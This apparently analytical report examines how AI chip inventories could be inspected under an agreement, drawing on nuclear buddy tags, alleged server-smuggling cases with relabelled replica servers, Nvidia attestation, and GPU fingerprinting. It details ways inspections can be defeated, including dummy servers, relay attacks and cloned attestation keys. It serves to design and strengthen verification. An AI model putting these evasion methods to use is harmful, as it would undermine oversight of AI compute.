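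Failing to recognise a genuine item is a serious fault, because it puts an honest operator under suspicion. If an identity test wrongly rejected one genuine chip in 100, and its errors were independent, an honest operator presenting 60 chips would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. Inspectors would need a second test to settle such cases, or they would soon learn to ignore the first test.

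### A tag that records being moved

Governments may refuse to let a rival attach anything to a nuclear warhead. They worry that a tag might make the warhead less safe or reliable, and that reading the tag would bring inspectors too close. In the early 1990s Sandia proposed the "buddy tag" to get around this. It stays near the weapon without touching it. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, revived the idea and built a prototype.

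Each country receives one tag for every warhead it declares and keeps as many tags at each site as there are warheads. When inspectors name a site, the host stops warheads and tags from entering or leaving and switches the tags on. Each tag then records whether anyone moves it. The inspectors arrive a day or two later, check that the tags are genuine and have stayed still, and count the warheads. If the numbers of tags and warheads differ, the host has broken the rules.

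Suppose a country declares 20 warheads but has 22, with 11 at each of two sites. It has only 20 tags, so at least one site must be short of tags. If the country knew which site the inspectors would choose, it could rush a spare tag there, but the motion sensor would show that the tag had just arrived. The sensor therefore helps guard against borrowing without requiring inspectors to be in two places at once.

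The sensor has to distinguish a deliberate move from disturbances such as a passing forklift or a slammed door. DeLand and colleagues decided that a tag should signal a violation if someone moved it more than a metre, but not if they moved it less than 75 centimetres, though they admit that these distances were arbitrary. A green light would mean that the tag had stayed still for the required time, perhaps 24 or 48 hours, and a red light would mean that it had moved. *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals* describes the motion detector, which uses accelerometers that aren't subject to export controls, so researchers in different countries can more easily build and test it.

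The prototype was far from a working device. Its batteries lasted a little over 24 hours, but the goal was a tag that would last ten years. *Development and Demonstration of a Buddy-Tag Prototype* reports experiments under "noisy" conditions that make real movement harder to recognise. DeLand and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they needed more tests to understand how well the tag performed. They still had to stage a mock inspection with several tags and have specialists try to defeat one.

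Three experts who reviewed the project pointed out that the tag is only as good as its tamper-detecting case and its unique identifier. They also stressed that someone must ensure no warheads leave after the inspector names the site, a problem the project had not tried to solve. One reviewer suggested using satellite positioning instead of a motion sensor. Satellite positioning might be accurate only to a few metres, but it could show that a tag had not come from another site many kilometres away.

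The most frequent criticism of the buddy tag was that it does not detect substitution: a host could put a mock-up beside the tag and hide the real warhead elsewhere. DeLand and colleagues reply that the hidden warhead would have no tag, so inspectors who found it would have clear evidence of a violation, and that the host would need a separate system to store and maintain it. They also suggest sealing the containers, or testing a random sample to confirm that they hold real warheads.

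Their first reply is weaker for AI chips, which are much easier than warheads to keep and use at another site. Cost is another obstacle. According to earlier work that DeLand and colleagues cite, an effective tag might reasonably cost a few per cent as much as the weapon it protects. On that basis, a tag for a $30,000 chip could cost perhaps $1,000. The prototype's motion sensor and case each cost several thousand dollars. Tagging each eight-chip server would be more affordable than tagging each chip, but it would not show whether anyone had replaced a chip inside.

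### What the host may cover up

Hosts object to inspections for reasons unrelated to cheating. Inspectors might learn how a weapon works or where its owner usually keeps it, and a long movement freeze can halt a base's operations. Arms-control agreements deal with this through "managed access", which lets the host restrict what inspectors see as long as the inspectors can still check what they came to check.

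New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile without seeing their design. The host could put a separate cover over each warhead, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes. They could measure rigid covers beforehand to make sure that no cover hid two warheads. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to look, from no more than five metres away. If something puzzled them, the two sides agreed on a view, and a member of the host's staff photographed it with the host's camera.

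Inspectors sometimes needed a radiation detector to confirm that an object was not nuclear. The host feared that a foreign detector might record too much, and the inspectors feared that one supplied by the host might record too little. Under New START, the host could supply up to three sets of detectors at each airport. The inspectors could examine them, partly dismantle them and seal their cases, and on later visits they chose which of the stored sets to test for use. A device for reading usage logs would raise the same worries, because an operator might suspect that it was copying model weights and an inspector might suspect that the operator had rigged it. Both could accept a device if they had each examined it and it could only be opened with both present.

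The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host a longer list of protective measures. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off screens that display data. It may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it has covered is not part of a violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may not use these rights to hide a violation.

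That list would need rewriting for a data centre. The convention treats computers as incidental equipment that the host can cover or switch off without affecting the inspection. In a chip inspection, the inspectors come to examine the computers, and shutting them down might destroy evidence still in memory. Random choice fits much better, because the operator can keep most of its racks closed to outsiders, provided that it could not have known which ones the inspectors would open. Operators could also cover screens, cable layouts and customer names, since inspectors need none of these to read a chip's number and its log.

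A movement freeze may disrupt a data centre less than it would a missile base, because the chips could keep serving customers while the racks stayed shut. Repairs would be the main difficulty. Some of the thousands of chips will genuinely fail during a freeze of a day or two, and New START's exception for emergencies would be easy to abuse if every failed chip counted as an emergency. The operator could instead switch off a faulty server and leave it in place until the inspectors had made their random selection. If a leak or a fire made that impossible, staff could move the server in view of a camera and leave it in a sealed room for inspectors to check.

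## Staged inspections in AI server smuggling cases

American prosecutors charged three men in March 2026, alleging that smugglers of AI servers had put serial numbers on replicas that did not work and shown them to inspectors. Such replicas avoid the expense of a real duplicate, such as a spare missile to carry a copied serial number. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors brought a second case. They allege that inspectors visited a data centre that could not run the servers a customer had ordered, and that the sale still went ahead.

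Both cases concern American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The inspectors were checking whether a buyer outside China still had its servers, or had somewhere to put them, which is simpler than checking whether a chip took part in a forbidden training run. The visits were by appointment, and the servers were supposedly in storage or yet to arrive, so the inspectors could not have picked a running chip at random and read its usage log.

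### The servers bought by Company-1

The Californian company Super Micro builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. The three men charged are Yih-Shyan Liaw, its co-founder, who was then on its board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker who worked for it as a contractor. The fullest official account is the U.S. Department of Justice's March 2026 announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

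Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order servers as though for their own business. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say it became one of Super Micro's 15 largest customers, according to Fortune (2026). The Justice Department gives no total for what reached China, but it values the servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone at no less than $510 million. If each server was worth $350,000, which is a guess, that would be about 1,460 servers holding 11,700 chips, nearly three times as many illicit chips as in the earlier example. However,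 an FBI official quoted in the department's announcement spoke of "hundreds of servers", which is hard to reconcile with sums this large, so the true number is unclear.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The charges announced in March did not include obstruction. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due to stand trial on 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Chang remains a fugitive. Sun's plea supports the outline of the prosecutors' account, but it does not prove every detail, or anything against the other two men.

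Super Micro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its own rules. The company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Nvidia said that compliance was a "top priority" and that it gives no service or support to diverted systems (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*).

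### Two inspections of the same replicas

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, says that Company-1's growing orders worried Super Micro's compliance staff, who put shipments on hold and started audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also say that Chang worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

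The auditors expected to find the servers in storage. Prosecutors say the defendants and their partners filled the storage sites with thousands of replicas. The real servers had already gone to China. The Justice Department has published photographs of some of the replicas in a warehouse rented for an audit in August 2025. On another occasion, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, a company auditor was allegedly off-site entertaining himself when he should have been at an inspection.

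In December 2025 the US Commerce Department, which enforces the export controls, did its own inspection to check that Company-1 still had its servers. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the August replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the replicas in Super Micro's boxes. Sun also allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the indictment, add that a defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

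The Justice Department's announcement does not say how much warning the smugglers had of either inspection. They had plenty of time to prepare for the first, because making thousands of replicas takes longer than a day or two. By December the replicas already existed, so the smugglers needed only enough notice to change some stickers. The earlier estimates of how many servers a crew could clear in a notice period do not apply to a warehouse like this one, because the operator has moved the real equipment out long before and left replicas in its place.

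The announcement also doesn't explain why the replicas needed new labels. Perhaps the Commerce Department was asking about a different shipment, with different serial numbers. If so, the smugglers must have known which numbers to prepare, as an operator would if inspectors sent it their list of selected chips in advance. If Super Micro's auditors had put their own discreet mark on each server in August and shared their records with the Commerce Department, its officer could have discovered in December that the serial numbers had changed.

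The source of the labels is also uncertain. The Justice Department describes stickers being added to and removed from the replicas and their boxes, while Tom's Hardware says workers took them from the real servers. An inspector might recognise a badly printed copy, but the only clue that a genuine label had been moved from a real server would be damage from peeling it off.

A better register would not have solved this problem. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the Commerce Department's records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not what should be at a given site today. The rules do not generally require exporters or buyers to keep site inventories, although certain approved data centres must do so and report twice a year. With a complete inventory, the officer would have known which serial numbers to look for in the warehouse, but would still have found them if the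 replicas had the right stickers.

### Switching the servers on

The Justice Department said the replicas could not work, so an inspector who tried to start one would have exposed it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors physically test whether equipment operates, examine the labels for tampering, and check the company's representatives against names and credentials that the company supplied beforehand. But a company that was part of the deception could put the impostor on its list, so telephoning the law firm would be safer.

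An inspector who chooses which servers to test needs to test only a few. If every server in a warehouse is a replica, one test is enough. If half of the servers are real, testing five at random gives a 97% chance of finding a replica. If only one in ten is a replica, testing 22 at random gives a 90% chance. These probabilities don't apply if the operator chooses which boxes to open, because it can keep a few working servers near the door.

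Stored servers are inconvenient to test. An eight-chip server can draw 10 kilowatts or more, so a warehouse with ordinary sockets could not run one properly. The inspector would need a test bench with a suitable power supply, or would have to take the selected servers to a building that had one. Opening a server's case and checking for chips would be quicker, but a more careful forger might fill the case with broken or obsolete chips.

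An honest buyer may have good reasons to store servers, such as a delayed data centre. But stored chips are generally hard to inspect. They add no entries to usage logs, and remote location checks work only once the chips are powered and connected. An AI chip agreement might therefore limit how long an operator can store chips, or require it to start up any stored server that inspectors select.

Even a server that starts normally might be the wrong one. An operator with more money than a smuggler could use working servers with cheaper or older chips as stand-ins, or clean chips of the right model. Switching a server on rules out a non-working dummy, but inspectors would need electronic proof of the chip's identity to confirm which chip is inside.

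### What brought the schemes to light

Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the other broker preparing the replicas, and the Justice Department published stills from the recordings. It has not said whose cameras they were, when investigators obtained the footage or what first made them suspicious. It describes the relabelling as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether the Commerce officer was deceived. The August audit appears to have missed the deception, since some of the same replicas were still in use four months later.

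Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that on 12 May 2025 an undercover agent watched workers at a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia's labels on chips with those of an invented brand. Federal agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. Prosecutors charged a New York man with hiring the workers. They also charged an executive with helping to recruit inspectors for mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal that the chips were going to China.

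The labels in New Jersey made real AI chips look like something else so that the chips could leave without attracting attention, whereas the labels on Super Micro's replicas served the opposite purpose. Inspectors watching a data centre's exits during a movement freeze would face the New Jersey kind of relabelling, and would have to open boxes rather than rely on the labels. Inspectors in the server halls would have to look for false identities on the chips that stayed behind.

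In both American cases, the most direct evidence that prosecutors have described came from someone seeing people prepare the goods or a camera recording them. Inspectors in Iraq similarly learned more from the convoy at the back gate at Fallujah than they would have from the empty camp. Recordings of a loading bay or storeroom in the days before an inspection could reveal more than another hour of reading labels. But the operator usually controls the cameras in its own building, and a smuggler who expected investigators to see the footage would work somewhere else.

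### A site visit in Taiwan

The Taiwanese case involves servers with a more recent Nvidia chip, the B300. Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung have charged nine people. The details below are the prosecutors' account as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which draws on a report by Digitimes, a Taiwanese trade newspaper.

Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary sold B300 servers only to approved buyers, who had to sign a promise not to re-export them or sell them to parties under sanctions. An order for eight or more servers led to an inspection of the planned installation site. Flying Tiger Tech, a server trading company, obtained approval and ordered 130, saying it would use them in Taiwan. It ordered through an established, publicly listed distributor, so Super Micro never examined where Flying Tiger Tech's money came from.

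Flying Tiger said it would rent space in a commercial data centre, but gave the inspectors a price quotation instead of a signed lease. The inspectors visited in September 2025 and found a working data centre without the racks, power or network capacity for 130 B300 servers, but none of them objected. Super Micro approved the sale in batches of 2, 64 and 64 servers.

Of the first 74 servers, 16 went straight to China in January 2026, 50 went through Indonesia and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The remaining 56 were still in Taiwan when customs officers noticed that the exporters had declared them for Japan. The officers asked for a permit for strategic high-tech goods, and the defendants applied for one using faked pages from Super Micro's website. Once the scheme came to light, the authorities stopped these servers from leaving, but the other 57% of the order had already gone.

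Tom's Hardware notes that Super Micro's own audit missed this sales channel, which prosecutors uncovered. Super Micro, however, says its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities helped them seize 50 servers that someone had bought by deception through an authorised reseller, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*. It is unclear whether those 50 were part of the batch of 56.

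The September visit took place before delivery, so nobody could have counted the servers or read their serial numbers. It could show only whether the buyer had somewhere suitable to put them. A second visit a few weeks after delivery, to see the servers running, would have been much harder to pass. Inspecting only large orders leaves another gap, because a buyer could avoid inspection by ordering seven servers at a time unless the seller added up the buyer's orders.

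| Inspection | What the other side knew in advance | What inspectors saw | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro's audit of Company-1, August 2025 | Insiders at Super Micro allegedly managed the auditors' access | Replica servers in storage | The replicas did not work |
| Commerce Department inspection of Company-1, December 2025 | The smugglers allegedly had time to relabel the replicas | Some of the August replicas in Super Micro's boxes | The replicas did not work |
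| Site visit for Flying Tiger's order, September 2025 | A Super Micro manager allegedly coached the buyer | A working data centre | It could not run 130 B300 servers |

### Power as an upper limit

An inspector could have detected the mismatch in Taiwan by comparing the servers' power needs with the data centre's electrical capacity. An eight-chip B300 server draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so 130 of them need about 1.8 megawatts, excluding cooling. Many ordinary commercial racks supply only 5 to 10 kilowatts, less than one such server needs. The comparison would not have required opening a rack or learning anything confidential about the customer's work.

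The same check would have revealed even more about Company-1. At the price guessed earlier, $2.5 billion would buy about 7,100 servers, which would need more than 70 megawatts. Few buildings have a supply that large, and the owner and the electricity company would both know if one did. Avellar and Grunewald observe that an inspector can reason this way even without a list of serial numbers. If a buyer is supposed to have a very large number of chips and its site could not hold them, a violation has probably occurred.

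The question of capacity evidently came up in both cases, and the buyer answered it with a document. The American defendants allegedly made false leases, and Flying Tiger produced its quotation. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of export paperwork as having low effectiveness, partly because companies can forge it. Inspectors would do better to read the electricity meter, look at the transformers and ask the landlord directly. An installer's invoice would not have been reliable either, because Taiwanese prosecutors also allege a separate fraud in which the distributor paid 39 million New Taiwan dollars for installation work that nobody did.

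A visit to the buyer's address can expose a cruder scheme. Hao Global, a company near Houston that has pleaded guilty to smuggling, had been inactive for ten years before it began buying Nvidia chips in October 2024. It operated from a vacant office suite with a fake address. By May 2025 it had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips. Prosecutors think about $50 million worth of them reached China.

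Power capacity limits how many chips a site can run, but it can't show that any particular chip is there. An operator could declare 10,000 chips at a site with power for 10,000, run 9,000 there and keep 1,000 elsewhere. A meter reading might reveal the gap if the chips normally ran at full load, but power use varies with demand. Checking power capacity also can't show whether the chips are doing permitted work. It is most useful against an operator who has moved nearly everything and kept only a façade, as prosecutors allege in the Company-1 case.

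A large shortage of power can have an innocent explanation too. Buyers often order servers before their data centre is ready, because both take months. Sellers could deal with this by delivering servers only as the capacity to run them comes into service. In Taiwan, Super Micro split the order into three batches, but nothing in the reported account indicates that it waited for Flying Tiger to install one batch before approving the next.

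### Inspectors who want the sale

The people who allegedly undermined these inspections had reasons to want them recorded as passed. In the Taiwanese case, a sales manager at Nvidia's local office reportedly secured the servers for the buyer by emailing headquarters that the inspection was complete. A senior sales manager at Super Micro's subsidiary allegedly coached Flying Tiger through the review. According to the report, a second manager there found out where the servers were really going and accepted a share of the commissions instead of reporting it.

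The first 74 servers reportedly earned the smugglers $21.21 million, or about $287,000 per server. A smuggler with that margin can afford to pay an inspector or build a very good replica. The inspected side in an AI chip agreement might value evasion even more, especially if it were a government.

American law gives sellers only a limited reason to look closely for diversion. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and server makers are not responsible for what resellers do with chips unless they know that a reseller intends to divert them. Companies may not deliberately avoid learning this, and they must investigate warning signs, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business. But a company that inspects its best customers may lose billions of dollars in sales if it finds diversion.

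As an alternative, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the Commerce Department accredit independent auditors. No such system exists, and an auditor whom the exporter chooses and pays could still be a "friendly" one. An inspectorate could reduce this risk by assigning inspectors at random. If one inspector in ten would ignore a violation, an operator who can arrange which inspector comes needs only that one. But if the inspectorate sends two at random and each reports separately, the chance that both would ignore the violation is about 1%.

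Inspectors for an international agreement would not normally earn commission on the operator's chips, so they would have a weaker conflict of interest than a sales manager. They could still take bribes, or leak plans as the spies in UNSCOM's office did. Random selection would stop a corrupt inspector from telling the operator in advance which chips would be checked, but the inspector could still reveal the inspection date or report that a replica had passed.

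### Schemes that leave no court record

We can't estimate r, the probability in the earlier model that an inspector notices a stand-in, from smuggling prosecutions. The record leaves out anyone whose replicas passed every inspection and who avoided cameras, informants and customs officers. It may also leave out successful inspections, because a seller that visits an unsuitable site and refuses the order has no diverted servers to report, and the case never reaches a court.

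They do fit the model's caveat that stand-ins may pass or fail together. Thousands of replicas apparently came from one operation and shared a flaw that an inspector would have found by switching on a single server.

An inspectorate could learn more about r by testing its own staff. It could hide replicas among the working servers at a cooperative data centre, send in inspectors who did not know where the replicas were, and count how many they found. The earlier example, with a sample of 60, required inspectors to notice at least 93% of stand-ins. To be 95% confident that its staff would meet that rate, the inspectorate would need them to find every one of 42 hidden replicas. The result would apply only to replicas as good as those in the trial, so the people making the trial replicas would need to put in as much effort as a determined operator.

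## Tests of whether a chip is the one it claims to be

Switching on a server exposes a non-working replica, but it does not show which chip a working server contains. A printed label, a serial number read by software, a secret key used for attestation, or a hardware fingerprint could help identify the chip. These identifiers differ mainly in what an operator must do to copy them.

### What it takes to copy each identity

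A printed label is the easiest to copy. A forger needs only a printer, or can peel the label off the real chip.

Changing the sticker on a chip does not change the serial number stored inside it, but inspectors would often read that number through the operator's own server. Whoever controls that server's software can make it display a different number, which takes a competent programmer but no laboratory.

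A secret key is much harder to copy because it never leaves the chip in normal use. The chip signs messages with it, and anyone can check a signature without learning the key. An operator would have to extract the key from the silicon or steal it from the manufacturer for every chip it wanted to impersonate. In the earlier example, that means two or three keys if inspectors send their list ahead, but all 4,030 if they draw the numbers on site. A copied key works exactly like the original, so examining the signatures would not reveal the copy.

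A chip's hardware fingerprint is not stored on the chip. The inspector measures it each time from small variations that the factory could not avoid and nobody can reproduce on purpose. If the measurement takes an input and gives a different output for each one, engineers call it a physically unclonable function. To imitate one, an operator would have to predict its outputs without using the real chip.

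Researchers disagree about whether keys or fingerprints are more secure. *CPU-Auth* (2026), a paper on identifying ordinary processors, describes fingerprints as inherently less secure than a dedicated component that stores keys, though cheaper to use on many machines. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, prefer fingerprints for AI chips because someone with physical access might extract a key. The answer depends on the attacker, because a stored key protects well against someone on the internet but less well, as Shavit warned, against an operator with unlimited physical access. For that operator, a fingerprint is probably the hardest of the four to copy, although few people have tried to forge one for an AI chip.

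### How an Nvidia chip answers a challenge

Nvidia fuses a different secret key into each of its current data-centre chips and issues a certificate that lets others check the chip's signatures. This is part of what Nvidia calls confidential computing, which covers the Hopper generation (including the H100) and the later Blackwell and Rubin generations, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

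*What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, sets out the order of events, and Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the checks. For an inspector, attestation would work like this:

1. The inspector's computer generates a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and sends it to the server that holds the chip.
2. The server passes the nonce to the chip. The chip's firmware collects "measurements", which are hashes of its software and security settings, adds the nonce, and signs the whole report with the secret key.
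3. The inspector's computer obtains the chip's certificate and follows a chain of signatures back to Nvidia. It also checks that Nvidia has not revoked the certificate.
4. The computer checks the signature on the report and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. A report recorded on an earlier occasion fails here.
5. It compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for that version of the software.
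6. The inspector looks up the device's unique number in the chip register, to see whether this is the chip whose number came up in the draw.

Nvidia describes attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. That is enough for a customer who is willing to rent any genuine chip, but an inspector has to confirm which chip it is, and so needs a trustworthy register of chips as well as a valid signature.

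With attestation, the inspector also has to trust Nvidia. Anyone who controlled the company's signing keys could certify an impostor, so a government that suspected Nvidia of helping the US government might not accept attestation as final. Fingerprints don't require trust in Nvidia if the inspectorate measures and records them itself.

### Cloned keys and relays

A device on the inspector's bench can pass attestation in two ways without being the selected chip. If the operator has cloned the selected chip's key, any device with access to the copy can sign as that chip. In a relay, the device on the bench forwards the nonce to the selected chip, which is running somewhere else, and returns the report that the chip signs.

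A valid signature does not rule out a relay, in which the device on the bench passes the inspector's request to the real chip elsewhere and the real chip signs the report. The fresh nonce shows that something holding the key answered after the inspector asked, but not that it was the device on the bench. Intel's service for checking attestations makes its nonces expire, which stops people from using old ones, but a relay needs only a fraction of a second, so it can answer before the nonce expires.

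If a chip signs its usage log together with the inspector's nonce, a relay can hide where the chip is but not what it has done, because the inspector still receives the real chip's log, including any snapshots of a forbidden run. An operator might use a relay to keep 1,000 registered chips at a secret site while stand-ins answered for them at the declared one. With a cloned key, the operator could also sign a false log, hiding both the chip's location and its use. Inspectors should refuse any log that the chip has not signed together with their nonce, since an operator could otherwise combine a relayed identity with a clean log from the stand-in.

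SecurityWeek reported that researchers with physical access to commercial, general-purpose server processors have extracted attestation keys from them. This does not show that anyone has copied a key out of an AI chip. Intel acknowledged the research in a security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), and repeated that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its protection.

Nvidia sets a similar limit. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "basic physical attacks", such as eavesdropping on the connection between a chip and the rest of the server, among the threats that the design covers. It places "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service out of scope. Denial of service, such as cutting the power, is a minor problem for an inspector, who can treat a chip that does not respond as a failed inspection. The exclusion of sophisticated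 physical attacks is far more serious. Nvidia designed the feature to protect customers from the company that hosts their work, which has little reason to dismantle its own chips, whereas an operator hiding a forbidden training run has a strong reason to do so.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post about secure hardware, separates attestation from the questions of who physically controls the hardware and whether it is protected from tampering. Processor makers supply the attestation, but someone else has to supply evidence on the other two questions. In a chip inspection, the inspectors would have to supply that evidence.

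### Checking a chip's neighbours

Inspectors might be able to detect some relays from the wiring around a chip. The chips in an eight-chip H100 server exchange data through switches, and Nvidia's attestation report can include a list of a chip's physical connections to them. If a stand-in relays the challenge to a chip in another building, the list should describe the connections in that building. Nvidia's newest switches and several of its network cards can also attest, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, so inspectors might be able to compare the two ends of a connection. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 chips.

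Cloud customers similarly want to know that the host processor and AI chips they use belong to one trusted system. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft technical standard, proposes binding together evidence from the host processor, its software environment and its Nvidia chips, so that nobody can swap out any of them.

These measures make it harder to replace a single chip, but they don't stop an operator from moving an entire server or rack and relaying every answer from its new location. Kostal's combined evidence also relies partly on the host processor's key, and researchers have already extracted keys from host processors.

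### A race inside the chip

Tee and Happel tested whether a fingerprint could replace the key. Their method makes a chip's processing units race to update a shared counter. An Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100, has 132 of these units, which can work at the same time. The test program tells them all to add one to the counter, and each unit records the number it finds there, which shows the order in which it arrived. Small differences between chips affect which units tend to arrive first, so the combined results of many rounds serve as a fingerprint. Hohentanner and colleagues had used such races in 2025 to show that websites could identify visitors by their graphics chips.

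If every test were the same, an operator could record a chip's fingerprint once and replay it in later tests. Tee and Happel therefore start each test with a seed, a number that determines which part of each unit participates and how long it waits before each round. In a check on eight chips and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly distinct fingerprints.

For the main experiment, the researchers rented 24 H200s from a cloud company and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They treated eight of every ten runs as the registered record and the other two as later checks, then repeated the analysis with different splits. For each check, they found the most similar registered fingerprint and tested whether it came from the same chip.

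| Method | Correct chip identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| The better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

These are good results for a first attempt, but they leave much uncertainty for an inspector. If the true accuracy of paired runs were 98.5%, the bottom of the interval, the test would have a 60% chance of misidentifying at least one of 60 chips presented by an honest operator. The intervals also come from repeated runs on the same 24 chips, so they give little information about how closely other chips might resemble each other. There are 276 possible pairs among 24 chips, and about five billion among 100,000. An operator with 100,000 chips could search them for the stand-in that best resembled the selected chip.

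The experiment's task was also easier than an inspector's. Picking the closest match always gives a registered chip, even if the chip being tested was never registered, so an inspector needs a cut-off beyond which a match is too poor to accept. Tee and Happel found that runs on the same chip were usually much more alike than runs on different chips, but a chip occasionally gave an unusual reading. A strict cut-off would therefore reject some genuine chips, and loosening it to avoid this would let more stand-ins through. They did not measure how many errors of each kind a given cut-off would produce, so their accuracy figure cannot serve as r, the chance of noticing a stand-in.

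They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the fingerprints survive ageing, transport, a restart or a change of temperature. Nobody has tried to defeat the method either. Because Nvidia does not publish how its chips work inside, they developed the method by trial and error, and it is hard to argue that no one could simulate the race. Researchers have defeated some older physically unclonable functions by collecting many questions and answers and training a model to predict the other answers. Tee and Happel suggest developing several unrelated fingerprint tests and keeping some in reserve, so that an operator could not prepare for all of them.

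Inspectors would also need to record the correct answers in advance, because only the chip can produce them. Registering one seed takes eight runs, or about 23 seconds in total. Ten seeds per chip, probably plenty for occasional inspections, would take about four minutes. A daily remote check for five years, with a new seed each time, would require nearly 12 hours of registration per chip. The inspectorate would have to keep the answers secret, since an operator who stole them could reply without using the chip. Ideally, the inspectorate would register each chip at the factory. Inspectors can register a chip already in a data centre, but only if they rule out a stand-in at the time.

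### How distinctive and stable other fingerprints are

Hardware other than the H200 can also be fingerprinted. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how websites track people, reports that researchers have fingerprinted processors, graphics chips and memory. It also notes that software updates cannot remove the manufacturing variations behind these fingerprints. This would help an inspector, because an operator could not change a chip's fingerprint simply by updating its software.

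Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, timed how long each processing unit in an L40, an Nvidia data-centre chip, took to fetch data from memory shared across the chip. Two L40s had almost the same average, 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern across their units was quite different, and a classifier told the two chips apart every time.

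Two chips are too few to show that every L40 has a unique pattern. Part of the difference may come from which units the factory switched off, since each L40 has 142 working units out of 144. There are only 10,296 ways to choose the two missing units, so distinguishing 100,000 chips would also require finer manufacturing differences. The second L40 also ran a different version of Nvidia's driver, although Alpay and Başaran attribute the pattern to the silicon.

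In their tests, the average time for each unit hardly changed during an hour of heavy work, but finer details did. A model trained to recognise individual units while the chip was idle fell from about 99% accuracy to 8.5% when the chip was busy. Retraining it on busy readings brought accuracy back up to 91.4%. Inspectors would therefore have to measure a chip under the same conditions as when they registered it.

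*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tracked a similar timing pattern for six hours at full load and found almost no change. Six hours is very short compared with the years a chip spends in a data centre. The paper also reports telling two chips apart with 100% accuracy, but the chips were different products, so this is weak evidence that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model.

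*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses tiny rounding differences in a fixed calculation to identify a chip's model. This could catch an operator who replaced an H100 with an older or cheaper chip, but not one who replaced it with a clean H100, because the method cannot distinguish individual chips of the same model.

### Why distance makes a 2.9-second test unreliable

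Tee and Happel designed their test for remote use, in which a server would time the answer to limit how far away the chip could be. The next section covers such location checks. A run of 2.9 seconds is very long for this purpose. If its length varies by 1%, or the operator can make the chip run 1% faster, the server cannot account for 29 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so they could cover 5,800 kilometres in that time. Allowing for the return journey, the chip could be about 2,900 kilometres farther away than it seemed.

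A speed-up of about 7% would hide a move to the far side of the world. To place a chip within 100 kilometres, the server's estimate of the run time would have to be accurate to within about one millisecond, or 0.03%. Tee and Happel recognise this danger and mention both uneven run times and operators who overclock their chips (run them faster than the manufacturer intended).

An inspector standing at the chip does not need to calculate its location, so uneven run times do not matter for that purpose. But the same 29 milliseconds would let a device on the bench relay the test to the selected chip, in the next room or in another country, and return that chip's correct fingerprint without a noticeable delay.

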